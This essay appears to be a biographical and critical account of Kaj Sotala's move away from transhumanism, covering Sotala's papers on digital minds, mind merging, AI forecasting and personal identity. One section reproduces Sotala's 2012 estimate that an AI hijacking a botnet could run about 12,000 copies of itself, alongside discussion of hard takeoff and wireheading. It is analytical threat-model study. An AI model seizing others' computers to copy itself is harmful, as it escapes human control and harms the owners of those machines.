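# Kaj Sotala's move away from transhumanism

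## What Sotala hoped for and wrote about as a transhumanist

Kaj Sotala is a Finnish writer and former AI researcher who used to identify strongly as a transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits such as ageing, and the movement that promotes it. When someone asked where that identity had gone, Sotala answered in a short blog post, *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist*, published in February 2024. Sotala no longer found the label useful, but did not argue that curing ageing would be a mistake or that people should stop developing the technologies transhumanists want.

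Sotala studied at the University of Helsinki and became an early contributor to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI that grew out of AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts. In spring 2010 they went to California to live and work at the house of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI. The institute's call for applicants, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), offered volunteers flights, room and board for stays of a week to three months. Sotala later did paid work for the institute. *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, a progress review written in July 2012 by the institute's director (Muehlhauser, 2012), listed Sotala among the remote researchers working full time on papers, and the institute hired them as a research fellow late that year. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute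 (MIRI) in 2013. By September 2016 Sotala was a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016).

Sotala identified as both a transhumanist and a singularitarian. Behind transhumanism is a desire for new capacities, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), considers as old as the human species. Singularitarianism is the narrower belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is coming and that people should act to make its arrival go well. A person can want longer lives without expecting superintelligence.

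In the 2024 post, Sotala recalls hoping that molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule, would bring material abundance. Sotala also hoped that radical life extension, which would lengthen healthy human life far beyond its present span, would cure ageing, and that AI "would solve the rest of our problems".

Sotala's transhumanism also included a fear of AI, even in 2010. During the California stay, Sotala kept a travel diary under the username xuenay. *Travel diary, days 38-47* contains a joking interview with a housemate, Mike Blume. Sotala asked whether people would become digital beings running forever inside "Jupiter Brains", planet-sized computers, or whether robots would squash them and make them into paperclips. (The paperclips come from a stock example of an AI that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense.) Blume answered that smarter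 people seemed to put the chance of extinction at something like 60%. Sotala had already been speaking about such dangers at academic conferences. Sotala's publication list, *Academic Papers*, includes a 2009 talk on why people misjudge the safety of AI and a 2010 talk on how AI could come to threaten civilization.

### What a digital mind could do better

The hopes and the fear both appear in an article for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), which surveyed the factors that might put a digital mind ahead of a human one. A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer. It could be an upload, a hypothetical human mind moved into a computer, or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which engineers might build with little or no resemblance to human psychology.

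Sotala measures advantage by "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. Intelligence, allies and resources all add to it, so the article covers wages and hacked computers as well as algorithms. The four categories of advantage are hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of the human brain.

The simplest advantage of a digital mind is its hardware. It can move to a better computer, while people cannot drastically upgrade their brains. A mind that thinks 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of thinking time each year. Sotala qualifies this, because computers in 2012 were improving more by adding parallel processors than by making each one faster. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from *n* processors as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the program that can run in parallel. If *f* is 0.9, a thousand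 processors speed the program up slightly less than tenfold, since the remaining tenth still has to run step by step. Extra processors might therefore let a mind follow more trains of thought at once, which is closer to having a larger working memory than to thinking faster.

A digital mind with access to its own source code could improve itself by replacing its algorithms with better ones. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which better algorithms mattered more than faster hardware. Performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from faster machines multiplied by roughly 43,000 from better algorithms. A digital mind could also design new senses for itself. Sotala borrows Yudkowsky's example of a "codic cortex" that would recognize the same algorithm in two differently written programs, much as human vision recognizes a blue object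 under yellow or red light.

An upload could also change its own motives. An employer might copy an upload while it was rested and keen, delete it when it tired, and start again from the saved copy. But a mind that can change its motives can also fool itself through "wireheading", altering itself so that its goals only seem fulfilled. Sotala gives the example of an upload that escapes its distress over dying friends by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may not want to repair the damage.

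Digital minds differ most from people in how they could co-operate. Sotala cites a 2010 estimate that raising an American child to 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000, and people usually start productive work even later. Copying a digital mind is quick, and the only cost is the hardware to run it. Copies might also share one set of goals, which would remove the free-rider problem found in large human groups, where each member gains by leaving the effort to the others. A copy that did not mind being deleted, so long as others survived, could make large sacrifices for the group. A mind that had mastered a skill might also pass it to the rest as a module.

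The human handicaps are mostly faults of reasoning. People replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. For example, when asked how much a company will grow, they may answer with how much it has grown so far. They also model other minds as if they were human, which works poorly for an AGI. They may also have evolved to hold beliefs that win allies, whether or not the beliefs are true. An upload might edit out such biases, and an AGI might never have them. Sotala notes that an AGI could also misunderstand humans at first, since it may begin with no efficient model of human behaviour.

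According to Sotala, how much of this comes true depends on two unknowns, how fast hardware improves and how easily minds can be modified. Improving intelligence could be slow if it is closer to a collection of special tricks than to a compact theory. If hardware improves faster than software, the first digital minds could have far more computing power available than they need.

In the LessWrong thread on the survey's draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, one commenter thought the paper lacked substance and another found its treatment of uploads very unimaginative. A more useful objection appeared in a later discussion on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. According to that discussion, the advantages made a reasonably powerful case for machines having a decisive lead over people, but someone who predicts runaway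 self-improvement, or doom, must also show that the advantages are of the right kind to produce it. A machine could calculate faster than any human and co-operate perfectly with its copies without being able to design a better machine. Sotala had left open how far minds could realize these advantages, so the objection applies more to what others might build on the survey than to the survey itself.

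### Twelve thousand copies

In the article's one worked estimate, Sotala calculates how many copies of itself a digital mind could run if it took over other people's computers. The estimate uses figures available in early 2012 and measures computing speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second.

The starting point is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. Its 290,000 active clients together reached about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, or roughly 3.4 billion FLOPS each. Sotala assumes that a future personal computer will be a hundred times as powerful, which makes about 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. The hijacked network, or botnet, has 350,000 machines, the size of the largest botnets in one study, so its total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. If one mind needs 10¹³ FLOPS, then:

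(10¹⁵ ÷ 290,000) × 100 × 350,000 ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12,070

Sotala rounds this to 12,000 copies and calls the estimate relatively conservative because it assumes a digital mind would be no better at hacking than the best human criminals.

The result depends heavily on the last number, the computing power needed to run a mind. Sotala also quotes estimates of 10¹¹ FLOPS, from 1998, and 10¹⁴, from 1997. The same botnet could run 1.2 million copies at the lower figure and about 1,200 at the higher one. For uploads, Sotala cites a 2008 estimate by Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOPS. Even at the bottom of that range, the whole botnet could not run one upload in real time, so the 12,000 copies are copies of an efficient AGI. The size of the botnet is also uncertain, since another study found that effective sizes rarely exceeded a few thousand machines. The calculation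 also leaves out the practical difficulty of spreading each copy across about 29 home computers, which would have to exchange data over the internet as parts of a single mind.

Digital minds might not even need crime, since they could earn money and pay for their hardware. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala reasons that copying a worker is profitable as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run, so copying continues until the wage falls to the cost of the hardware. Each worker would be poor, but together they would be rich if they could act as a group. Hanson pictured billions of them packed into the volume of a skyscraper, paying rents that most humans could not afford. This is a kind of material abundance, but very different from the abundance that nanotechnology was supposed to bring.

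Sotala also writes that human extinction is possible if people have not prepared for a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI gains so much power so quickly that they have no time to react. The worry is that only a narrow subset of all possible goals may lead to outcomes that humans would like, and a group of digital minds with other goals could become more powerful than humanity. But Sotala thought that hard takeoff had perhaps received too much attention. Digital minds that developed over years or decades could also be dangerous, for instance if they stayed weak for a long time until some breakthrough upset the balance.

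The article reports other people's estimates of when uploads and AGI might arrive. A 2008 roadmap suggested that uploads might be feasible by mid-century, and that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for one sometime between 2019 and 2044. At a 2009 conference on AGI, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AGI able to pass the third grade by 2020, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2075. In a 2011 survey about human-level machine intelligence, the median dates for the same probabilities were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Sotala was studying the record of such forecasts at about this time. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI. An error in the dataset later undermined one of the paper's conclusions.

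### Merging minds

Hanson's uploads were copies, but each remained an individual. Since at least February 2009, when they sent a passage from a draft book to a transhumanist mailing list, Sotala had doubted that this would last. Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, compared a society to an airliner's cockpit crew. If the captain mishears flight control, the co-pilot can repeat the message, having heard it too, so the crew handles information as one system. Uploads could connect far more closely, brain to brain, and Sotala expected those who did to outcompete those who stayed separate.

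In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Sotala and the computer scientist Harri Valpola describe how two people's minds might be joined. They begin with the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million axons, or nerve fibres, that connects the two halves of the brain. After surgeons cut it, a patient can show signs of two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. They propose the reverse, connecting two people's brains densely enough that a single conscious process should have access to the knowledge of both.

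They guess that this would take at least millions of connections. In 2012 they could point to an implant with 96 electrodes, which let a paralysed person control a robotic hand, and to hearing implants with 16 to 22. Sotala and Valpola call the remaining gap a matter of scaling up and improving existing techniques. That is a confident description of a gap of at least ten thousandfold, though they concede that they are passing over many details that only experiments could settle.

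A direct link has a further drawback in their view, since it would probably leave the merged pair with only one focus of attention. They prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with it as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. The proposal rests on three assumptions about the cortex, the brain's outer layer:

- Most of the cortex runs variations of one basic algorithm, so engineers would not need to copy hundreds of different ones. In young animals, the region that normally handles sound learns to represent images if surgeons route signals from the eyes to it.
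- Attention arises from a competition in which each region favours one interpretation of its input and neighbouring regions tip the balance. An exocortex that followed the same rules, with enough connections, could take part.
- The cortex already moves information around without the person noticing, as when long-term memories form in the hippocampus and gradually settle elsewhere.

If all this holds, the exocortex is also a gradual route to uploading. The brain and the device would spend months or years learning to work together. As the biological brain aged, the device would take over more of its functions, until the person existed only in the exocortex and could be copied or moved to another machine. Other proposals involve cutting the brain into thin slices and scanning them, which Sotala and Valpola expect many people to dislike. They admit that engineers would also have to replace the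 parts of the brain outside the cortex.

For someone who hoped for a cure for ageing, this is a way to outlive the brain. Later in the article, Sotala and Valpola argue that competition among uploads could wear away their wish to preserve their personal identity, the philosophical term for whatever makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time.

Their argument is about reproduction. In rich countries, a top lawyer may have no children and a minimum-wage worker may have three, so skill at work does little to spread a person's traits. An upload with money can buy hardware and copy itself, or an employer can pay for the right to copy it. The number of copies then depends on how much the upload can earn and whether it agrees to be copied. Suppose the best worker in a profession is 0.1% better than the next best and accepts any number of copies. Every employer might choose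 that worker, which in a large profession would turn a tiny edge in skill into a multimillionfold edge in numbers. The copies share the original's attitudes as well as its skills.

If merging with other minds makes an upload more productive, those willing to merge will spread at the expense of those who refuse. Uploads that regard deleting one copy as no worse than brief amnesia will also spread, because researchers can experiment on them freely and keep whichever versions work best. Sotala and Valpola conclude that a large fraction of humanity could stop caring about preserving their personal identities. They liken such minds to bacteria, which trade genes and don't need a strict genetic identity.

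The conclusion depends on merging being worth the trouble, and Sotala and Valpola give plenty of reasons why it might not be. Minds may have incompatible aims, secrets to keep, or a fear that an enemy has built a flawed mind to sabotage them from within. Legislatures could ban merging, although Sotala and Valpola doubt that a ban would hold if the advantages were great. They ask whether forcing a mind to merge would amount to murder. Their closing list of open questions includes whether the long-run outcomes would be desirable.

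### The two papers in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has uploaded a human being or built an exocortex that could take over from an ageing brain, and the mid-century date in the 2008 roadmap is still decades away. But AI systems already do work far above third-grade level, several years before the 2030 median from the 2009 conference. Companies run many copies of one model at once, as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Another copy needs little more than the hardware to run it. People dispute whether these agents have minds, but Sotala's point about copying applies to anything that can do the work. The agents' earnings go to the companies that own them, a possibility Sotala mentioned in 2012. The argument about identity, however, concerned human beings who had become software, and there are still none.

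## The reasons Sotala gave for dropping the label

In the 2024 post, Sotala gives five reasons for no longer identifying as a transhumanist or singularitarian:

- Not much seemed to be happening with nanotechnology, life extension or AI. This is a claim about the world.
- Where something was happening, Sotala could not contribute much. This is about their fit for the work.
- Trying to work on these things directly was bad for Sotala, which is also a matter of fit.
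- Sotala had come to care less about some of the issues. They used to be driven by a fear of death, for example, and reading and thinking about personal identity weakened it.
- Sotala had other big problems in life, which left transhumanism with a smaller share of their concern.

Together, these reasons explain why Sotala lost interest in transhumanism, but none of them is an argument against it. People who don't know Sotala can check only the claim about the pace of technology.

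Sotala sums up the reasons by saying that the identity had stopped being "a useful emotional strategy", or a way of handling a strong feeling. The phrase was familiar on LessWrong by then. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources updated in April 2023, mentions the many people who had posted their emotional strategies for facing doom after Yudkowsky wrote a bleak essay about AI. Sotala's own strategy was older. Their identity as a transhumanist had given them hope about things they felt strongly about.

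A person can sustain this kind of hope only if they expect the technologies to arrive, or at least feel that they are helping to bring them about. By Sotala's account, both of these weakened. Sotala also needed the hope less once they feared death less, and it was not solving their other problems. The summary therefore explains all five reasons quite well, but it only describes how useful the belief was to Sotala, and a belief can stop being useful to someone without becoming less true.

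### The cycle Sotala described in 2009

The post includes a passage from 2009 in which Sotala anticipated part of this. Sotala described what happens to people who discover transhumanism online and divided the process into excitement, disillusionment and reorientation.

In the excitement phase, a newcomer comes across ideas such as radical life extension and superintelligent AI, subscribes to the mailing lists, joins a local chapter of the World Transhumanist Association and tries to tell everybody about the ideas. They probably spend hundreds of hours reading. Sotala thought this phase typically lasted several years.

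The newcomer still agrees with the philosophy but becomes disillusioned on realizing that discussing the technologies will not make them arrive. The same people keep repeating the same arguments. Sotala's example is the debate over whether an upload of you is "just a copy", which a subscriber has learned to ignore by the twentieth time it comes up. The newcomer may also wonder why transhumanism needs a name, since people have been adopting new technologies for thousands of years and nobody calls cell phone users "cellphonists".

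In the reorientation phase, some people renounce transhumanism because they find the label pointless and think it mostly attracts people prone to hype. Others decide that the movement's goals require a different kind of effort, such as reaching a larger audience or getting a technical education and doing the research themselves. Sotala counted themself among this second group. Such people lose interest in the mailing lists because they are too busy working for the cause or, Sotala added, because they have seen how much work it would be and have stopped trying.

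Sotala offers this passage to illustrate the complaint that little was happening, but it fits that complaint loosely. In 2009 they wrote that talking about medicine or nanotechnology was a poor way to advance them, not that either had stalled. That is closer to the worry about being unable to contribute. The passage also shows that Sotala already doubted the label when they agreed with the philosophy and intended to work for it.

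### Into AI strategy research and out again

Sotala then did roughly what the passage recommends. They went to the Singularity Institute's house in 2010, finished a master's degree in computer science in 2015, and spent several years on AI strategy research, the study of how advanced AI may arrive, its risks, and what could be done about them.

Sotala's publication list has eleven peer-reviewed papers and book chapters from 2012 to 2019. After two 2012 articles on digital minds, they are mostly about dangers and remedies. Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed responses to catastrophic risk from AGI (2015). Two workshop papers covered how a machine might learn human concepts (2015) and human values (2016). These were followed by an article on how feasible it would be to develop superintelligence rapidly (2017) and a book chapter on different ways AI could cause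 a catastrophe (2018). The latest entry, from 2019, is an article with thirteen co-authors on the long-term future of civilization.

Nothing on the list is about nanotechnology or the biology of ageing, so when Sotala writes that working directly on the transhumanist hopes was bad for them, they are referring to research on AI. They seem never to have pursued a career in either of the other two fields.

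Sotala writes that they did not enjoy AI strategy research much and did not feel very good at it. Part of the trouble was that they found it depressing to think all day about how AI might destroy everything they valued. Eventually they explicitly decided to stop until they felt better, and the decision itself was enough to make them feel better. Sotala does not say when they made it.

An outsider can't easily tell whether Sotala was right about contributing little. Eleven papers in eight years is a respectable output for someone who was a student for part of that time. But Sotala's aim in 2009 was to help achieve the movement's goals, and a peer-reviewed paper may have no effect on how AI turns out. Sotala's judgement of their own enjoyment is much harder to dispute.

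Sotala meant to stop the research only until they felt better, but they have not gone back to it as a job. On their LessWrong profile in 2026, Sotala mentions the research as something they used to do and reports making a living as an emotion coach and writer.

Many other transhumanists went from discussion to specialized work. For a 2022 Gizmodo essay, a co-founder of the Toronto Transhumanist Association asked some of the movement's veterans what had become of it. Sandberg, who had co-written the estimate of the computing power needed for uploads, thought the movement had mainly had an effect as "intellectual salons", where people found important issues that they later worked on professionally. Sandberg's examples were Bostrom's work on existential risk and Yudkowsky's on AI safety. Sotala's 2009 cycle describes such careers well, but it has no phase for a person who takes up the work and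 finds that it makes them unhappy.

### Was little happening?

Sotala's complaint about the pace of technology covers three hopes, and they have fared very differently.

Radical life extension had not arrived by February 2024 and still has not as of December 2026. The longest confirmed human life remains that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122.

One commenter took a more generous view in the LessWrong discussion of Ihor Kendiukhov's *Requiem for a Transhuman Timeline* (2026), an essay mourning the future that transhumanists used to expect. The commenter would already call the rise in average life expectancy at birth, from 32 years in 1900 to 71 in 2021, radical life extension. Another replied, from memory, that most of the rise came from fewer deaths in infancy. Adults also live longer on average, but mostly because more of them reach an old age that some people have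 always reached. Sotala had hoped for a cure for ageing, and the rise in the average is little evidence of progress towards one.

Molecular nanotechnology has done no better. The machines Sotala had hoped for did not exist in 2024 and still do not. Futurists had largely turned to other subjects long before 2024. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, suggests that a futurism centred on nanotechnology and its chief promoter, Eric Drexler, flourished in the 1990s, and that one centred on Yudkowsky and AI eclipsed it in the 2010s. By 2022, according to the Gizmodo essay, people were talking more about the gene-editing tool CRISPR than about nanotechnology, and Sandberg listed "imminent life extension" among the 1990s ideas that now looked quaint.

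Sandberg pointed out, though, that smartphones, gene therapy and RNA vaccines had all become normal, and thought people were already living in "a partially transhuman world". This is a fair point about technology in general, and it supports Sotala's joke about cellphonists, because people adopted these things without calling themselves transhumanists. But a vaccine is much less than a cure for ageing, and Sotala was complaining about the advances they had hoped for.

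AI is the exception. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year before the 2024 post, and several people in the discussion of *Requiem for a Transhuman Timeline* say the direction of AI became obvious that year. In a comment under the 2024 post, Sotala wrote that they used language models quite a bit and that AI clearly seemed to be the most important near-future thing. The AI agents of late 2026 are far more capable than the models Sotala was using then.

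One commenter under Sotala's post argued that AI had advanced faster than medicine because its builders did not have to work out how the brain produces intelligence. They could make their systems larger and keep whatever scored better on measurable tests. In medicine, regulators want years of study before patients can have a new implant, and an ageing body fails in many ways that affect one another. The commenter concluded that transhumanism would have to wait for a medical superintelligence. The difference in speed, at least, is real, since a developer can test a new model within days, while a trial of a treatment for ageing may have to follow people for decades.

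The complaint was and still is right about life extension and nanotechnology, but it was out of date for AI by the time Sotala published it. However, Sotala was describing how things had come to feel over many years, most of them before ChatGPT.

The complaint gives a transhumanist who longed for a cure for ageing a reason to be discouraged. It does much less to explain why someone would stop being a singularitarian, because the arrival of superintelligence looked more plausible in 2024 than in 2009. Sotala must have given up that label mainly because the work suited them badly and because they increasingly doubted that AI would bring the future they had hoped for.

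In an essay, Kendiukhov argues that transhumanists lost to people who wanted to speed up AI, not to traditionalists or conservatives. One commenter went further and described the AI companies' programme as a form of transhumanism that is now in power, though they said half of its protagonists are in denial about what they are creating. The same commenter doubted that the older programme had ever had much of a chance, because no society had made curing ageing a major priority. Someone else objected that medieval and early modern alchemists had worked hard at it. These opinions fit the pattern of one hope advancing quickly while the other two made no progress.

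### The charge of rationalization

The most serious criticism in the debate under the post was about Sotala's reasoning. One commenter recognized a pattern that, they said, was depressingly common:

1. A person tries to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.
2. The person fails, for various reasons.
3. The person gives up, which is probably a good move if the work does not suit them.
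4. The person then starts to rebuild their beliefs around whatever helps their mental health, partly to justify having given up.
5. The person announces the new beliefs to others, perhaps with a hint that others should follow.

The commenter marked the last two steps as danger zones and thought Sotala's story was probably an example. Sotala replied that they had not meant to recommend anything, but could see how the post might read that way, and asked what they were supposed to be rationalizing. The commenter answered that Sotala had given up on transhumanism as a useful idea of what to aim for, which is a separate question from how much Sotala could personally contribute. The commenter added that Sotala had stopped pinning their hopes on AI, which might mean several things, some of them mistaken. The commenter allowed that this could be a misreading, and that Sotala's conclusions might be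 correct even if they had started from a rationalization.

Sotala answered that the two of them had different ideas of what an identity is. For Sotala, an identity is partly a model of what they are and of what distinguishes them from other people. They identify as Finnish because they have Finnish citizenship, have lived in Finland and speak Finnish as their native language, and these facts help to predict what they will do. If Sotala stopped contributing to transhumanism but kept the label, it would lead to wrong predictions. Keeping it would feel more like rationalization than dropping it would.

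Sotala still thought that many transhumanist ideals were good and worthy, and that it was great if people pursued them. They compared this to their attitude to museums. Sotala is glad that museums exist and that people run them, but only visits one occasionally, and so does not identify as a "museum-ologist". They also denied having turned away from AI as a subject. They would gladly have a solution that led to aligned AI, but had given up the half-conscious wish for AI to arrive soon and relieve their anxiety.

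This is a good answer to the claim that Sotala had abandoned transhumanist aims, but a less convincing general account of identity. Running a museum is a job, whereas many labels describe what a person believes. People call themselves socialists or Christians without doing much about it, and others still find the label informative. LessWrong's *Transhumanism* page defines the word as "the belief or movement in favour of human enhancement". Sotala has left the movement, but someone who approves of its ideals would seem to hold at least part of the belief.

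The reply is also in some tension with the post. In the post Sotala judges the identity by what it did for their feelings, and in the reply by whether it describes them accurately. Both standards supported dropping the label in 2024, since it had become unhelpful and inaccurate. But the commenter was worried about people who decide by the first standard and use the second to justify the decision afterwards, and the phrase "emotional strategy" gives some reason to suspect Sotala of doing this.

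The commenter's charge weakens some of Sotala's reasons more than others. It does not affect two of them, Sotala's unsuitability for alignment work and the other problems in Sotala's life, and the commenter agreed that people unsuited to the work should stop. The charge has more force against the claim that little was happening, since a person looking for a way out might accept that too quickly, but the claim was true of life extension and nanotechnology.

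The change in what Sotala cared about is more open to doubt, because a philosophical view that makes death less frightening is comforting to believe and no experiment can test it. That is a reason to examine the arguments for the view carefully, but it does not show that they are bad.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that Sotala rebuilt their beliefs for comfort. By 2024 their expectations about AI had become darker, which would be unlikely if they were looking for reassurance. They have kept writing about the subject since then, and six of the twenty latest posts on their profile, the newest from August 2026, have language models in the title. They also doubted whether the label was needed as early as 2009, before most of the research that they later gave up. None of this rules out rationalization, which people are bad at noticing in themselves, but it makes the pattern the commenter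 described a poor fit for the post as a whole.

### People who kept the label, and people who rejected the idea

Another commenter had gone through almost the same process as Sotala but still identified as a transhumanist. They had keenly supported Humanity+, the later name of the World Transhumanist Association, and had been excited about upgrading humans. Then they became disillusioned with progress in the relevant fields, came to believe there is no persistent self, and decided that AI was the only critical development under way.

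The commenter kept the label because they understood it differently. They had always cared less about curing death and building enhancements than about considering what humanity will become, or what it might be worth becoming, after certain changes in technology. A person could have done this in the 1800s. The commenter also believed that people who want to become more than human should be able to, and cared about the experiences of future beings whether or not they would be one themselves.

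Two people can agree about the slow progress and the absence of a self but disagree about the label, because neither point is enough to make someone stop being a transhumanist. Sotala also relied on the rule that an identity should follow what a person does. The other commenter did not, and considered thinking about the future enough to be a transhumanist.

Justice De Thézier, who founded the Quebec Transhumanist Association, left for a different kind of reason. According to First Things' *A Transumanist Loses That New Time Religion*, a blog post by a critic of the movement, De Thézier spent a year as a self-appointed devil's advocate within the World Transhumanist Association before quitting. De Thézier objected to uncritical support for technology, a tribal "us vs. them" mentality and a weakness for "future hype", and concluded that these flaws were inherent in transhumanism, so no individual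 could reform it. Sotala already knew this kind of criticism. Their 2009 passage described people who renounced transhumanism as a magnet for hype, and Sotala placed themself on the other side. Fifteen years later they had dropped the label too, but without adopting De Thézier's view that transhumanism itself was flawed.

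## Personal identity and the fear of death

Only one of Sotala's five reasons, their weakened fear of death, rests on a philosophical argument. Anyone who dreads dying of old age has a reason to want a cure for ageing, or an upload that could outlive the body. But Sotala came to believe that there is "probably no persisting identity over time anyway", and that "in some sense I probably die and get reborn all the time". On this view, the death at the end of a life resembles something that has already happened to the person countless times. The phrase "in some sense" still allows for another sense in which a person does persist.

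Other people have lost the fear in a similar way. *My attitude towards death*, an essay from the same online community, distinguishes suppressing a long-term fear of death from dissolving it. It suggests that most people in the West suppress the fear, and that their hostility to longevity research is a defence mechanism. The few who dissolve it usually do so by changing their idea of personal identity. Sotala seems to belong to this group, since they felt the fear openly and then argued themself out of much of it.

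### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

Sotala worked out much of the argument in response to a puzzle from Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). Yudkowsky imagines a person who runs as a computer program. If someone copies the program, and one copy will see red and the other green, it seems that the person should expect to see each colour with 50% probability.

Now suppose that this person buys a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. The lottery is a quantum one, so every ticket wins in some branch of reality. The person suspends the program before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience the win, and merges them into one again. If it loses, the program simply wakes up. If every copy counts as much as a single person, the winning branch has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, against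 roughly 1 for the losing branch. The chance of waking up to a win is then:

1,000 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 99.9%

The person has become almost certain of seeing a win without affecting the draw at all. Yudkowsky considers several responses and is reluctant to accept any of them:

- People could really steer their own experiences like this, using a kind of psychic power that nobody else could detect.
- The person should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen, as Bostrom suggested. This breaks the ordinary rules of probability. Someone who has won at five seconds will almost certainly still have won at fifteen, so the 99.9% should carry over.
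- Nobody has a personal future. In five seconds there will be a Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears, but neither will be the present Yudkowsky "continuing on".
- Extra copies do not add experience. But in a universe so large that random matter somewhere forms a copy of any brain, these accidental brains would then count for as much as ordinary ones, however rare they were. The trick might also work again if each copy saw a slightly different scene and forgot the difference before merging.

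Yudkowsky also points out that quantum branching avoids the problem, because splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged. Nobody knows how to apply a similar rule to copies of a program.

Sotala was most interested in the denial of a personal future. Yudkowsky could not give up the question "What will I see happen next?" and did not think a selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff by reasoning that somebody else would hit the ground. In *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity*, Sotala (2013) tries to explain why that question feels unavoidable even if it has no deep answer. His explanation concerns subjective expectation, the sense that one will have a particular future experience.

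### Why the brain keeps a self

Sotala begins with an evolutionary argument. A heartbeat or a reflex works without any concept of a self, but an animal that reasons about its own interests needs some idea of whose interests they are. A fuzzy sense of personal identity is enough, as long as serving this "self" usually also serves the organism.

The sense of personal identity is very hard to lose. Sotala quotes an acquaintance who, through meditation, could for a while switch off the experience of being someone or attach it to a flower vase, but the usual experience then came back. Sotala also noticed a mistake in their own thinking. They had sometimes remarked that disbelieving in personal identity was convenient, because tomorrow's person would be somebody else and they did not need to be nervous on that person's behalf. But this still assumes that one can ask whether the two are the same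 person and answer "no", while for someone with no concept of personal identity the question would have no answer.

The same criticism applies to Sotala's 2024 claim that a person dies and is reborn all the time, since there must be a self for it to die. Taken literally, the claim replaces one long-lived self with many short-lived ones, which is different from having no self. The remark about convenience is also relevant to the charge of rationalization. Sotala held these views by early 2013, too early to have invented them as an excuse for leaving AI research, but they were already a comfort.

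Sotala asks what would happen to decisions if the concept of personal identity disappeared. An AI that only wanted paperclips could carry on as before. A human choosing between computer games and studying has to compare what they expect to experience soon and later, but "they" would no longer refer to anyone. Sotala compares this to a program crashing. In practice, old habits would probably take over while the brain rebuilt its sense of self. That could also explain why Yudkowsky cannot resolve to care only about future selves who win the lottery. The losing versions would wake up with a broken goal system and go back to the last one that worked.

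The remaining clue is that expected experience moves people more than abstract reasoning does. Sotala mentions a 2011 paper in which Orseau and Ring argued that many learning agents would choose a "delusion box" that fed them rewarding observations, whatever was happening outside. People often refuse such delusions because they care about the world as they understand it. But their immediate experience also affects them. Someone who works from home may know that many people on the internet admire them and still feel low in status. Sotala suggests that evolution limited the influence of abstract reasoning because one false premise can lead it to a crazy conclusion.

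The brain therefore has two overlapping systems. The older one learns from reward and predicts what this organism will experience, which requires a self. The newer one reasons abstractly and has less influence on behaviour. On this view, personal identity is a working concept that human brains need, but it doesn't correspond to anything fundamental in the world.

One reader objected that optimization programs run without a sense of identity, and suspected that the human sense of it is a record of one's reputation. Sotala answered that the claim was only about how human brains work. Another reader thought that even a purely abstract planner would have to identify which body in its model was its own. This makes a self look less like an evolutionary leftover, although knowing which body is one's own now does not settle which future person one will be. Sotala conceded that the argument was "just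 logic so far", with no working model behind it, and that the evolutionary story might be completely wrong.

Mitchell Porter objected that Sotala assumed from the start that the lasting self was an illusion and asked only why brains produce it. I think this is the most important criticism, because an evolutionary explanation of a belief does not make the belief false. Evolution also equipped people to form true beliefs, such as the belief that tigers exist. The 2013 post can explain why a person who rejects lasting identity would still feel that they have one, but rejecting it requires a separate argument.

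### What Parfit adds

Much of that case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) describes a common belief that any future experience must be either mine or not mine, whatever happens in between. He thought this belief makes people "more depressed by the thought of aging and of death".

Parfit replaced it with a relation that philosophers call R, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. *A Transformationist Account of Personal Continuity* (2014), a dissertation chapter that builds on this view, lists the connections as memories, intentions and dispositions. Overlapping chains of these connections make up continuity. The blogger Edralis explains that Parfit equated personal identity with R only where R holds between one earlier and one later person. If a person split into two, R would hold between the original and each of the two,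 but they could not both be identical to the original, since they are two people. Each would still have everything that ordinary survival provides, which suggests that identity is not what matters in survival.

Connectedness also comes in degrees. Nobody has measured it as a single number, but if it fell by 2% a year, a person would be only about 36% connected to themself after fifty years (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). This matters for the fear of death because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, special concern for a future person seems justified only if that person will be me. If being me is a matter of degree, the concern may be too.

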